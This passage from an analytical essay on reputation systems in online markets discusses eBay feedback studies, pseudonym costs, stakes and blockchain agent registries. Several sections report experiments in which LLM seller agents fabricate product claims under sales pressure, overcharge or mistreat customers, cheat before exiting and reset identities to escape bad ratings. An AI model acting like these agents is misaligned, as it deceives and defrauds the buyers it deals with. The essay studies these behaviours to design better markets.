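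This need not contradict the steep fall in sales in the eBay histories, because the two studies measured different things. Swanson listed the same number of lots under each name, so only the buyers could react. In the histories, a discouraged seller could also list fewer goods, and Cabral and Hortaçsu acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a loss of bidders. Buyers also had little trust in the experiment's new names to begin with, and 35 pairs are too few to reveal a small effect. Together, the studies suggest that a bad rating hurts an established seller's sales, partly because the seller expects it to and lists fewer goods.

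### Better conduct or fewer bad sellers

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. Sellers had been using these ratings to punish buyers who complained, and eBay explained that buyers had become afraid to be honest. In the deterrence condition, the new rule raised p, the chance that a cheated buyer does something the rest of the market can see.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined every eBay sale of electronics from July 2007 to July 2009. After the rule change, the percentage of negative ratings halved, even though buyers could now complain safely. Disputes fell by 17 per cent, and low scores on eBay's detailed ratings, which buyers already left anonymously, fell by 19 per cent. This last drop is especially good evidence of better service, because the rule did not directly affect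 those ratings.

A market can improve in this way because its sellers do better work or because its bad sellers lose business to its good ones. Hui and colleagues separate the two effects with a simple calculation, which they illustrate with a market of two sellers:

| | Share of sales, before / after | Bad sales, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Poor seller | 40% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
| Good seller | 60% / 80% | 5% / 1% |
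| Whole market | 100% / 100% | 7% / 2.8% |

If both sellers had changed their conduct but kept their old market shares, 4.6 per cent of sales would have gone badly. Better conduct thus explains 2.4 of the 4.2 percentage points of improvement, or 57 per cent, and the shift in market share explains the other 43 per cent. If only the market shares had changed, 6 per cent of sales would have gone badly, so by this calculation the shift explains 24 per cent. Neither calculation is more correct, so Hui and colleagues report both.

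| Measure of bad service on eBay | Improvement due to custom moving away from bad sellers | Improvement due to better conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low detailed ratings | 75–77% | 23–25% |
| Complaints | 60–70% | 30–40% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49–60% | 40–51% |

An estimated 49 to 77 per cent of the gain came from reduced adverse selection, mainly because bad sellers left, though some stayed and sold less. For each negative rating a seller had given in return for one it received, it sold about 18 fewer items over the next six months under the old rule, and about 72 fewer under the new rule.

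Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied the same rule and came to the opposite conclusion. They followed about 15,000 eBay users who had goods for sale in May 2007 and found no increase in their exit rate. Among those who stayed, the average detailed rating rose by about 0.06 stars from 4.71, a fifth of the gap to a perfect five. Sellers who started below the midpoint gained 0.09 stars, and those above it gained 0.03. Klein and colleagues infer that even careless sellers found it cheaper to improve than to leave.

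Hui and colleagues reply that these users had already lasted a year when the rule changed, and experienced sellers are less likely to leave than newcomers. Counting only departures also misses sellers who stay on the site but sell less. When they applied their own calculation to Klein and colleagues' data, the shift in buyers' purchases between sellers still explained 48 to 58 per cent of the improvement. Their reading is stronger because it counts both effects. But neither study has a comparison group of sellers unaffected by the rule, so other changes on eBay in 2008 may have contributed to the gains both measured.

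The split matters for the claim that buyers hold coercive power, which works by making a seller comply for fear of a penalty. A careless seller that starts packing its parcels properly fits that description. If the seller carries on as before and loses its customers, buyers have penalised it without changing its behaviour. By Hui and colleagues' figures, only 23 to 51 per cent of the improvement came from sellers changing their conduct. The rest resembles shoppers learning which restaurant is bad and eating elsewhere.

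Those percentages probably understate the effect of the threat of bad ratings. They measure the effect of one rule, and sellers that already behaved well in 2007 for fear of bad ratings had little left to improve. Some sellers may also have responded to the threat by leaving, because they expected the new ratings to ruin them, rather than by improving as buyers wanted. Customers can also switch sellers faster than sellers can improve. Hui and colleagues generally attribute more of the gain to customers switching when they look one month after the change than when they look three months after.

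### When an LLM seller does not connect its loss with its lie

A human seller whose sales collapse after a complaint can usually guess why. Yang and colleagues found that LLM sellers often fail to connect the lost sales to the complaint. The penalty score in the study includes an allowance for mistaken complaints.

Yang and colleagues first told LLM merchants to advertise only attributes that their products really had, while also putting them under pressure to outsell their rivals. Across the four models, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims that merchants added to their listings were still not supported by the product's full record.

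The prompts gave the models conflicting instructions. In one, the merchant's only stated objective was to be more attractive than its competitors. Another ended with an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the request for honesty. These rates are therefore better evidence of how easily an owner's demand for sales overrides an instruction to be truthful than of how often a model would lie unprompted.

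Yang and colleagues reworded the request in six ways, from a polite appeal to a checklist. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation made much difference. With that warning, and under pressure to win at all costs, GPT-4.1 mini fabricated 48 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 per cent, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed at 81 and 72 per cent. Lying also worked on LLM shoppers, who chose a padded listing over an honest one for the same product at least 80 per cent of the time.

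Since shoppers do not spot the lies in advance, the pressure has to come from complaints afterwards. Written as a formula, the penalty P that the platform deducts from a merchant's reputation in each round is:

P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

- D is the share of buyers who complained in that round.
- τ (tau) is the allowance, about 0.075, so max(0, D − τ) is the excess, or zero if there is none.
- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a rating of up to five stars.
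- λ (lambda), about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as harsh at five stars as at none.
- c sets the overall strength, and the platform chooses it.

Suppose c is 1 and 17.5 per cent of buyers complain, which is 10 percentage points more than the allowance. A five-star merchant loses 0.46 of reputation, or 2.3 stars, while a one-star merchant loses 0.17, or just under one star. If only 6 per cent complain, neither loses anything. Each round, every merchant also regains a fixed fraction of the stars it is missing, so one that stops lying recovers. Merchants with fewer stars get fewer buyers.

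The merchants saw their stars and sales in every round. They were told in their prompts that sales depended on reputation, but nobody told them that false claims lowered it. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection step called SPARC. When a merchant's score falls, a program inserts a short note telling it that its reputation and sales have dropped, that something it changed in its last listing is hurting it, and that it should reverse the change. The note doesn't mention honesty or identify the offending claim.

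To find out what changes a merchant's behaviour, they compared four groups:

- Merchants in group A could lie at no cost, because the platform kept their reputations high whatever they did.
- Group B could also lie for free, but received a neutral note about the organisation and wording of their listings.
- Group C faced the penalty and received the neutral note.
- Group D faced the penalty and received the SPARC note.

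The neutral notes arrived in the same rounds as the SPARC notes, so that timing could not explain a difference. Group B lied about as much as group A, and group C about as much as group B, so the penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote, even though it reduced their sales. Only group D became more honest. When its merchants kept the note for the rest of the run, group D's fabrication rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than group B's with Gemma and Llama, the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower with the other two. When merchants did not keep the note, they stopped lying while their score was falling and started again when it recovered.

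Yang and colleagues' experiment does not quite establish their claim that the reformed merchants acted from self-interest rather than obedience. The SPARC note is an instruction to the merchant to undo its last change, and merchants received it only after a fall in reputation. Because no group received the note without such a fall, a merchant may have been protecting its sales or following the note.

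Explaining the incentive to merchants worked much less well than SPARC. In another test, the prompt stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Merchants under the penalty then often wrote that they should withdraw a claim to recover their sales, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50 per cent. With SPARC it fell to between 6 and 31 per cent.

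The penalty still helps buyers when the seller learns nothing from it. A dishonest seller with a low star rating reaches fewer customers, so fewer people fall for its claims, much as bad sellers on eBay lost business without improving. In an open market, this effect may be more dependable than getting sellers to learn, because the platform does not control the seller's software. The platform could send the SPARC note as a message, but the seller's owner decides whether the agent reads it, though an owner who cares about long-run sales has a reason to allow it.

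Knowing the rules did not help LLM merchants cheat well. Yang and colleagues told some merchants that the platform forgives a small rate of complaints and advised them to stay just under it, without giving the exact figure. A perfectly calculating liar could mislead about 2 per cent of buyers this way without penalty. The LLM merchants lied far more than that, lost their reputations, and misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may judge the limit better or work out without a note that a lie lost them a sale.

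### Buyers that follow the price

Sellers have no reason to reform if the buyers they cheat keep coming back. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found buyers who did this in markets for expert services, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not, as in car repair or medicine.

Each market had four experts and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1. In every round, each customer had a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and cured only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and cured both. A cure was worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market received $1.60. Experts posted a price for each treatment before the customers chose an expert. An expert could then give the cheap treatment to someone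 with a big problem, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

Each market ran for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, experts kept the same label throughout, so customers could remember who had treated them badly. In the other half, the labels changed at random. Customers never heard about one another's experiences, so any image they formed of an expert came from their own dealings and not from gossip.

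| Instruction to the experts | Customers' total earnings, labels changing / fixed | Total earnings of experts and customers, labels changing / fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | $160 / $55 | about $245 / about $155 |
| No stated goal | $103 / $184 | $234 / $322 |

If all four customers had stayed out for all 16 rounds, they would have earned $102, which is more than they earned when they could recognise selfish experts. Those experts tried to give the cheap treatment to nearly everybody in both kinds of market. Experts without a stated goal gave the wrong treatment for a big problem almost every time when their labels changed, and 87 per cent of the time when customers could recognise them. Customers gained a good deal from this small improvement.

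Few customers entered the market at the opening prices, but almost all did once competition had pushed prices down, and they stayed when the treatment failed. They could have worked out that buying was a mistake. An expert that always gives the cheap treatment cures half its customers, so a visit is worth $5 on average. At a price of about $4, that leaves the customer with $1, less than it would get by staying out. The expensive treatment always works, so customers whose treatment failed also had evidence that the expert had defrauded them, but they did not use it.

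Human players in an earlier laboratory version of the game responded more to reputation. When customers could recognise experts, wrong treatment fell from 73 to 64 per cent and overcharging from 79 to 62 per cent. Human customers also spread out more, with about 1.5 for each expert who had any, compared with about three among GPT-5.1 customers, who tended to crowd around the cheapest offer.

Reputation had little chance of restraining a purely selfish expert in this design. Everybody knew which round was the last, so backward induction predicts fraud from the start, and an expert that cheated one customer lost at most that customer. All four experts in a market also had the same instruction, so a customer who left one selfish expert could only go to another. In Emerson's terms, this lack of better alternatives gave the customer little power over the expert.

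The goal the owner gave the expert had a much larger effect than reputation. Experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer gave the wrong treatment for a big problem in 2 to 5 per cent of cases. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that requests for honesty fail, because their merchants were also told to win sales.

Even when customers could recognise them, however, fair experts earned only about $0.93 a round on average, compared with $1.57 for selfish experts and $2.17 for those with no stated goal. When customers could not recognise them, fair experts earned nothing. Recognition raised their earnings, but an owner would still have earned more by telling an expert to be selfish. Erlei and Meub did not put fair and selfish experts in the same market, where customers could have left one for the other.

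## How sellers escape the penalty

The experts in Erlei and Meub's markets could cheat openly because their customers kept coming back. Even where buyers leave and warn one another, a seller can gain from cheating if it takes its profit before the warnings spread, or if the warnings are about a name it no longer uses.

### Choosing when to cheat

A seller that secretly plans to quit has no future sales to protect, and its good record makes its final sales easy. Slow ratings let it cheat for longer. If ratings appear three rounds after a sale, a seller that gains $4 each time it cheats can do so in each of its last three rounds and leave with an extra $12 before anyone reads a complaint. Something like this seems to happen on eBay. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that sellers' negative feedback there rises by 44 per cent before they exit. Some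 of that rise may not be deliberate, since sellers that are merely losing interest would also get more complaints.

Newcomers have a similar opportunity, because buyers have no record of their conduct. With the same three-round delay, a new seller can cheat in its first three rounds without losing a sale. It loses sales after that, unless it can return under another name and cheat for another three rounds.

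A patient seller can also wait for a large sale before it cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, the $4 seller's future business is worth $36, so it will not risk its reputation for $4. But if its record on $10 lists wins it a $500 order on which it could gain $200 by cheating, that gain is more than five times what its reputation is worth. The men with the fake painting on eBay used their good ratings in this way. Giving expensive sales more weight in the score helps, and a buyer can also protect itself by keeping each order small enough that the seller would gain less than $36 by cheating.

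### Free names and the price of being new

A seller can escape a boycott completely by changing names if buyers treat newcomers like anyone else. The $4 seller could cheat in every round, return each time under a fresh name and earn $8 a round, twice what an honest seller earns. Buyers can stop this only by treating new names worse. Suppose a new name costs a seller D dollars of profit in its first round. A cheat gains an extra $4 this round and loses D in the next, so honesty is at least as profitable if δD is at least $4. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, D must be at least $4.44, which is more than a round's honest profit. Buyers cannot tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer, so genuine newcomers lose at least $4.44 too.

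Real newcomers may not lose that much. In the postcard experiment on eBay, buyers paid about 8 per cent more for lots under the established name, so a newcomer would earn about 75 cents less on a $10 sale. A cheater who returned under a new name would have to sell at that discount for nine rounds before the loss outweighed the $4 gained by cheating.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation a large community can sustain when names are free. In their game, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. At the end of each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so the average stay is 1/α periods. Everyone can see what each name has done but not who is behind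 it.

When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. If new names are free, however, a defector can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could still keep everyone cooperating by threatening to all defect forever once anybody defects, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that a small share of moves go wrong by accident, and look for a rule that sustains cooperation despite these accidents.

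The rule they find is that newcomers pay dues. A newcomer who meets an established player cooperates, and the established player sometimes defects. To see how often the established player must do this, consider someone who defects against a partner in good standing:

- The defection gains 1 point today.
- With probability 1 − α the defector is still in the game next period, and has to return as a newcomer.
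- If it then meets an established player who collects dues, it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- If it meets another newcomer, it loses only the extra point it could have collected in dues itself.

A share α of the players it might meet are newcomers, so the average loss when dues are in force is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. For the expected loss to match the gain of 1, established players must collect dues with probability 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. This probability is 58 per cent if a tenth of the players leave each period. The average payoff per period is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. A player loses about half a point over an average stay of ten periods.

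That is a small loss, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable rule does appreciably better when the population is large and accidents are rare. Established players must do better than newcomers by enough to discourage anyone from defecting and starting again. Letting established players take from newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because the established players receive part of what the newcomers lose. Making newcomers play for small stakes until they have a record wastes more, because nobody receives the value they lose. Charging dues only after a period in which somebody misbehaved would barely reduce the loss, because in a large population somebody misbehaves by accident in almost every period.

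Newcomers' dues take many forms in practice. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait until their cheques clear. When people trade Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation sends the card first. A price discount is less wasteful than the dues in the game-theoretic model, where each defection reduces the total payoff by one point, because the buyer gains whatever the seller gives up. But discounts keep out honest sellers that cannot afford to start.

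### Fees, bonds and names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick consider making the dues explicit by charging a fee for each name. If the market shares the money among its members, people who expect a short stay may not recover their fee, and others have a reason to stay after they lose interest. If the market keeps the money, the fee may exclude people. In their example, the rich feel a fee only a hundredth as much as the poor do, and a tenth of the players leave each period. The fee then has to be above 111 points to stop a rich player from defecting to gain 1 point. A poor player earns at most about 10 points in an average stay, so would never pay it.

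A bond is a deposit that the trader forfeits for misbehaving. It costs honest traders less than a fee because they get it back, but somebody has to judge who misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick consider this a drawback because people on the internet often distrust central authorities.

One proposal is to give traders names they cannot replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and certifies one name per person for each market. A blind signature lets it do this without learning which name it has certified, much as a clerk could sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper and so mark the letter inside. Honest people choose certified names because traders distrust uncertified ones, and a cheat who ruins a certified name cannot get another. In the proposal's model, this restores full cooperation apart from accidents. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis,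 2026) makes a similar case for online discussion, using credentials that people cannot transfer and proofs that each account belongs to a distinct person.

In a market of software sellers, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, because programs are easy to copy. All of an owner's selling agents would then share one record, so a dishonest agent would damage the reputation of the rest, which gives the owner a strong reason to control them all. Cheats could still use other people's identities. The market also has to decide how widely one name should apply. Friedman and Resnick point out that a single name for all auctions makes a bad record harder to escape, but also links activities that a trader may have good reason to keep separate.

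### What GPT-4o sellers planned and did

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* gave LLM sellers the chance to use these escapes in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, controlled ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation five times. A high-quality product costs the seller $4, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one makes $6, instead of the $4 it would make on a real one, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers rate each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which becomes public after a delay.

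In every round, the researchers also asked each seller five questions outside the game and did not store the exchanges in its memory. Each question described a situation and offered two answers, one exploitative and one not.

| Escape | What the seller had to imagine | Share choosing the exploitative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating before leaving | This is the final round, after which the market deletes its reputation | 100% |
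| Identity reset | Its fraud has earned it many bad reviews, and it can clear them by starting again | 63% |
| Cheating as a newcomer | The market has just opened and buyers cannot see its history | 43% |
| Buying a good name to use later | It could cut its prices to gain a high score quickly | 23% |
| Cheating before ratings appear | Feedback is slow, so it can hide faults for a while | 16% |

These are stated intentions about imagined situations, and the wording of the questions matters. The question about the final round asked whether the seller would switch to low quality, which is dishonest only if the seller advertises high quality. The question about bad reviews described every seller as having committed fraud, whether or not it had. The question about cutting prices described something sellers in this market could not do, because the platform fixed prices. The 100 per cent figure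 is probably best read as evidence that GPT-4o understands that a reputation has no value in the last round.

Sellers wiped their records and re-entered the market about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once per seller. Their instructions listed this among the available actions, so they did not devise it themselves. In the same results, they advertised about 132 low-quality units per run as high-quality, or 26 per cent of everything they listed. Elsewhere, the paper's figure for a market with ratings alone is 45.8 such counterfeits among 357 sales, or 13 per cent, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

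A bigger problem with using this experiment to judge the pressure of bad ratings is that buyers had more money than they needed and bought every product on sale, so no seller lost a customer because of a thumbs-down. The researchers acknowledge that a seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated in every round. It could spend its $18 budget on nine low-quality units and make $54 by lying about them, or make $16 by honestly selling four high-quality units. But the sellers had been told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and most of their sales were honest. Their resets are hard to interpret because bad ratings did not reduce their sales.

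### Warrants

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, staking $8 on a claim of high quality or $2 on a claim of low quality. After the purchase, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer received the stake. A seller caught passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one lost $2 overall instead of making $6.

If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a warranted lie earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns if p is above a quarter. A buyer gains by challenging when it thinks the chance of a lie is above one in eight. Buyers no longer have to threaten to buy elsewhere, because they can take money the seller has already deposited. The threat of a challenge therefore doesn't depend on future sales, and it works just as well in the seller's last round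 or against a seller that plans to change its name.

Sellers sold an average of 45.8 counterfeits per run without warrants and 14.0 with them. With warrants, sales also rose from 357 to 462, sellers' total profit from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485. The 14 remaining counterfeits earned their sellers $84, exactly $6 each, so apparently no seller lost a stake on them. Either sellers left the warrant off when they meant to lie, or buyers did not challenge the ones that had it. A warrant restrains only the sellers that attach one. Buyers who want every seller to attach one have to refuse expensive goods without it, but these buyers bought everything.

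The researchers then gave sellers bad news about their business and compared the two kinds of market again.

| News that sellers read | Counterfeits sold per run, ratings only | Counterfeits sold per run, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due and money is short | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

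Under the price war, the benefit of warrants nearly vanished. With only five runs, and results that varied by seven or eight counterfeits from run to run, the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 counterfeits could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces the profit on honest sales. But the platform set the prices and never changed them, so the news about competitors affected only the sellers' expectations, not their profit on honest sales.

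It is also odd that sellers under pressure cheated far less than sellers who were not. Only the sellers under pressure could message one another, which may explain the difference. The first row is therefore a poor baseline for the others, and it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

### When a good name makes theft more tempting

Gatta and colleagues show that a seller with a long, good record is not always the safest to deal with. It has more to lose, but buyers also entrust it with more money.

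In their model, the business v that buyers bring to a seller in one round grows with its score and with the length of its record. An honest seller keeps a fee f on each dollar. A cheat takes a share θ (theta) of all the money at once and then pays a fixed cost κR (kappa-R) to start again. The market may also require a stake, set as a fraction κS of the business. A cheat loses the stake, while an honest seller gives up a fraction a of the stake's value each round because it could have used the money elsewhere. Leaving aside what careful work costs, cheating pays more than honesty in the current round if

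[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] · v > κR

Suppose a cheat can take half the money it handles, the fee is 5 per cent, and starting again costs $10. With no stake, the bracket is 0.45, and cheating pays more once the business in hand exceeds about $22. With a stake of 40 per cent and a = 0.02, the bracket shrinks to 0.058 and the limit rises to about $172. Raising the stake to 46 per cent makes the bracket negative, so cheating never pays more, however much business is in hand. Careful work costs something too, so the real limits are somewhat lower.

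All this ignores the seller's future profit. To bring it in, Gatta and colleagues compare the value of staying honest with the value of cheating now and rebuilding afterwards. They get an exact answer for the case where each round barely changes a seller's record, so that an honest seller can expect about the same business in every round. With no stake, honesty is then worth fv/(1 − δ), and the theft is worth θv plus whatever the new name brings. Both the fees and the theft grow in proportion to v. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if

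θ > f/(1 − δ)

This means the money a cheat can take from each dollar of business is worth more than all the fees it would ever earn on that dollar. When the fees are worth more, a better reputation makes the seller more reliable.

In the example, sellers with a discount factor below 0.9 will cheat once they have enough business. The deterrence condition from earlier gives the same threshold, since cheating gains 45 cents on a dollar of business that would otherwise earn 5 cents a round, and 0.45/0.50 is 0.9. A seller with a factor of 0.95 never cheats, however much business it has. One with a factor of 0.8 stays honest while it is small, because the money it would make by cheating, minus the future profit it would lose, is less than the $10 cost of starting again. Once its business passes about $40 a round, it cheats, assuming that a new name brings in almost nothing at first. A buyer that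 chose this seller for its excellent record could be choosing it just when cheating had become profitable.

A stake changes the discount factor below which a better reputation adds to the temptation to cheat. With 40 per cent staked, that threshold is 0.58. If the cost of holding the stake, a, is greater than 1 − δ, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a seller with a lot of business, because it reduces the income from staying honest. Gatta and colleagues prove that this never makes an honest seller cheat if a is smaller than the fee, but they leave open the case where it is not.

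These exact results hold only when reputations change slowly. For reputations that change faster, Gatta and colleagues prove only that, under certain conditions, a better reputation cannot reduce the temptation to cheat. The temptation can rise without becoming strong enough to make the seller cheat. They also solved the model by computer and found that the exact formula was accurate when each round had a weight of 0.001 in the seller's record. At weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula no longer matched the true boundary, and a better reputation increased the temptation for some sellers and reduced it for others.

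In the computer solutions, cheating was generally worthwhile for fewer sellers when it forced them to start again under a new name than when they could keep the old one with a damaged score. This may not hold in markets that treat newcomers better, because a new name in those runs attracted only 1 per cent of the business of a seller with a perfect record, a very heavy form of what Friedman and Resnick call dues. The model is not based on data, and nobody has measured what share of the money they handle real software sellers could steal.

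### What a public registry records

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is the most developed attempt to give software agents a lasting record without a central operator. It proposes three public registries on a blockchain, where nobody can delete an entry. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, description and service addresses. The reputation registry stores feedback under each agent's number. The third registry records the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

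In the draft on Ethereum's standards site, clients rate sellers from 0 to 100 and can add labels and a link to details such as proof of payment. A client can revoke its feedback, and anyone can attach a response, such as evidence of a refund. The draft also required the seller to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. This was meant to limit spam, but a seller that planned to cheat could refuse to sign. The registry now accepts feedback from anyone, so sellers can no longer block ratings this way, but the protection against spam is gone.

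An owner whose agent has a bad record can register another, because the registry makes names permanent but doesn't require owners to keep using them. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the protocol identity that ERC-8004 provides from an economic identity, which it does not provide and which would tie an agent to someone who can be held accountable.

Owners can also sell a registered name, because it is a transferable token. This could help with the last-round problem. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which a seller that can privately sell its name when it leaves has a reason to keep the name clean until then. But a buyer who finds an agent with 500 good ratings cannot assume that the current owner earned them. In another of Tadelis's models, skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a weaker sign of quality but not a worthless one.

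A seller that trades on several blockchains can escape a bad record without changing its name. The developer behind *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes running one agent on three chains, where it has three ID numbers and three separate scores, and nothing on any chain proves that they belong to the same agent. According to the proposal, about 200,000 agents are registered across more than 23 chains. An agent's registration file can list its other registrations, but an owner with a bad record on one chain has an incentive to omit that registration.

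The registries so far contain little that buyers can act on. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined three chains up to May 2026 and found that only 3 per cent of registrations on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one working service. Between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of coordinated fake identities. Removing the suspect feedback left 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 per cent on Base with no feedback at all.

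The shortage of genuine feedback makes it easier for a cheat to start again under a new identity. Dues work only if buyers can tell newcomers from sellers with a real record. On Base, nearly nine in ten rated agents have no genuine feedback, so a buyer that avoided them all would have few rated sellers left, and a cheat that starts again looks much like the rest.

ERC-8004 has no staking mechanism of its own and leaves the penalties for failing an independent check to other systems. In its forum discussion, one contributor argued that a simple bond would not provide enough security for most uses without a way to verify work and settle disputes, and that any particular scheme would suit only some of the many kinds of agent.

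### What stakes cost honest sellers

A stake can cost a seller less than dues. If buyers prove every case of cheating, a stake of just over $4 deters the $4 seller. At 2 cents per dollar per round, holding it costs the seller 8 cents a round, or about 80 cents in present value at a discount factor of 0.9. The dues that would deter the same seller came to $4.44. If buyers can prove only a quarter of cases, the stake and the dues must both be four times as large, and the stake still costs much less. The market must also hold the stake until buyers have had time to complain, or the seller can withdraw it and leave.

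The cost of holding a stake looks larger when profits are thin. In the example with a 40 per cent stake, a seller that handles $100 of business earns $5 in fees and gives up 80 cents of that, or 16 per cent, to hold its $40 stake. Sellers with little capital may not have the $40, and a market that requires it would exclude them, as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee excludes the poor.

Stakes can also make honest sellers less careful. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required stake never increases the effort an honest seller finds worthwhile, and may reduce it. In their model, careful work improves the seller's score, which brings in more business later. But more business requires a bigger stake, so each extra dollar of business earns less, and the seller has less reason to work for it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest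 paying interest on stakes or taking them in assets the seller could not easily use for anything else. Interest seems the safer choice, since an asset with no other use may be worth little to the seller, who would then hardly mind losing it.

The warrant experiment could not detect any of these costs. Each seller produced about 3.6 high-quality products per round. Staking $8 on every one would have taken about $29, but each seller had only $18 to spend. Either most of the products had no warrant or, more likely, the stakes did not come out of the sellers' budgets. The researchers calculate that warranted goods would have a smaller advantage if stakes and production had to share one budget.

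The simulation also had access to the true quality of every product, so a $1 challenge always produced the right verdict. In the address market, somebody would have to check the list. If a reliable checker charged $10, a buyer claiming an $8 stake would lose $2 even when certain to win, and the seller would know that.

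## False, biased and extorted ratings

Few markets have the resources to check every disputed sale, so they accept most ratings without checking them. Ratings can mislead buyers in four main ways. Sellers use fake buyers to praise themselves, and rivals post false complaints. Some cheated buyers keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Other buyers threaten to post a bad review unless the seller gives them something it does not owe.

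A few false ratings hurt a seller with a short record far more than one with a long record. Under the beta score, a new seller with six good dealings scores 0.875, just enough for buyers to pay $10 for its address list.

| False complaints | Score with 6 good dealings | Score with 600 good dealings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.993 |

A single false complaint drops the new seller below the 0.87 that buyers require, and the seller then needs seven more good dealings, at a lower price, to recover. It would take 90 false complaints to push the established seller below that threshold.

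### Fake praise and false complaints

A seller with no record needs only six invented buyers to reach 0.875, but one that cheats regularly has to keep adding fake ratings. Suppose the $4 seller cheats every fourth buyer and all the cheated buyers complain. To stay above the bar, it needs about 6.7 good ratings for each bad one. Its honest sales supply only three, so it has to invent the other 3.7. Each act of cheating earns it an extra $4, so faking the ratings is worthwhile if each one costs less than about $1.09.

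A seller that buys from itself gets its own money back, so a fake sale costs it only the market's commission, though it must also run another account. An 11 per cent commission on a $10 sale would remove the profit from faking it. But the seller could fake sales of a ten-cent item instead, unless the reputation score gives more weight to expensive sales.

eBay's *Feedback manipulation policy* forbids any attempt to raise one's own score artificially or to lower somebody else's. The ban covers extra accounts that exchange praise, sales made only to earn ratings, and trade in accounts. An update of 10 October 2025 made clear that sellers may not offer any incentive for positive feedback. The policy also bans a less obvious attack, in which a buyer leaves positive comments on a seller but keeps giving it low marks on the detailed ratings. Another page from eBay counts buying something just to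 leave poor feedback as manipulation.

In *Customer Review Policy*, a new seller, Seller_2IsyAMZgtkkHG, quotes Amazon's rules, which forbid sellers, their families and their employees from reviewing the seller's own products or a competitor's. Sellers also may not steer unhappy customers to a private channel while sending happy ones to Amazon. The seller asked whether unpaid friends could post reviews. An Amazon employee replied that recruiting friends and family to produce false reviews would break the rules, but did not say whether a friend could write an honest one.

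Enforcing such rules can also hurt innocent sellers. In its *Policy warning*, Amazon asks sellers suspected of attacking a rival for evidence that they have not tried to harm a competitor with negative feedback, which an innocent seller may struggle to provide. The blockchain registries for software agents have the opposite problem because they have no operator to act against fake reviewers.

### Retaliation and silence

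eBay's sellers lost the power to punish complaints with bad ratings in 2008, but buyers on other sites can still face retaliation. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat*, note that many of the most successful platforms, including Airbnb, Uber and Upwork, still let both sides rate each other. Hosts and drivers have good reason to want to know about badly behaved customers, so the choice is not simple.

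Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2018), in *Dispute Resolution or Escalation*, found that letting traders withdraw bad ratings escalated disputes in laboratory markets. If both sides can agree to withdraw their ratings, a trader has a reason to post a negative one however the other behaved, because it can use that rating to bargain. For example, a seller that delivered a bad address list could post a complaint about the buyer and offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdraws its own.

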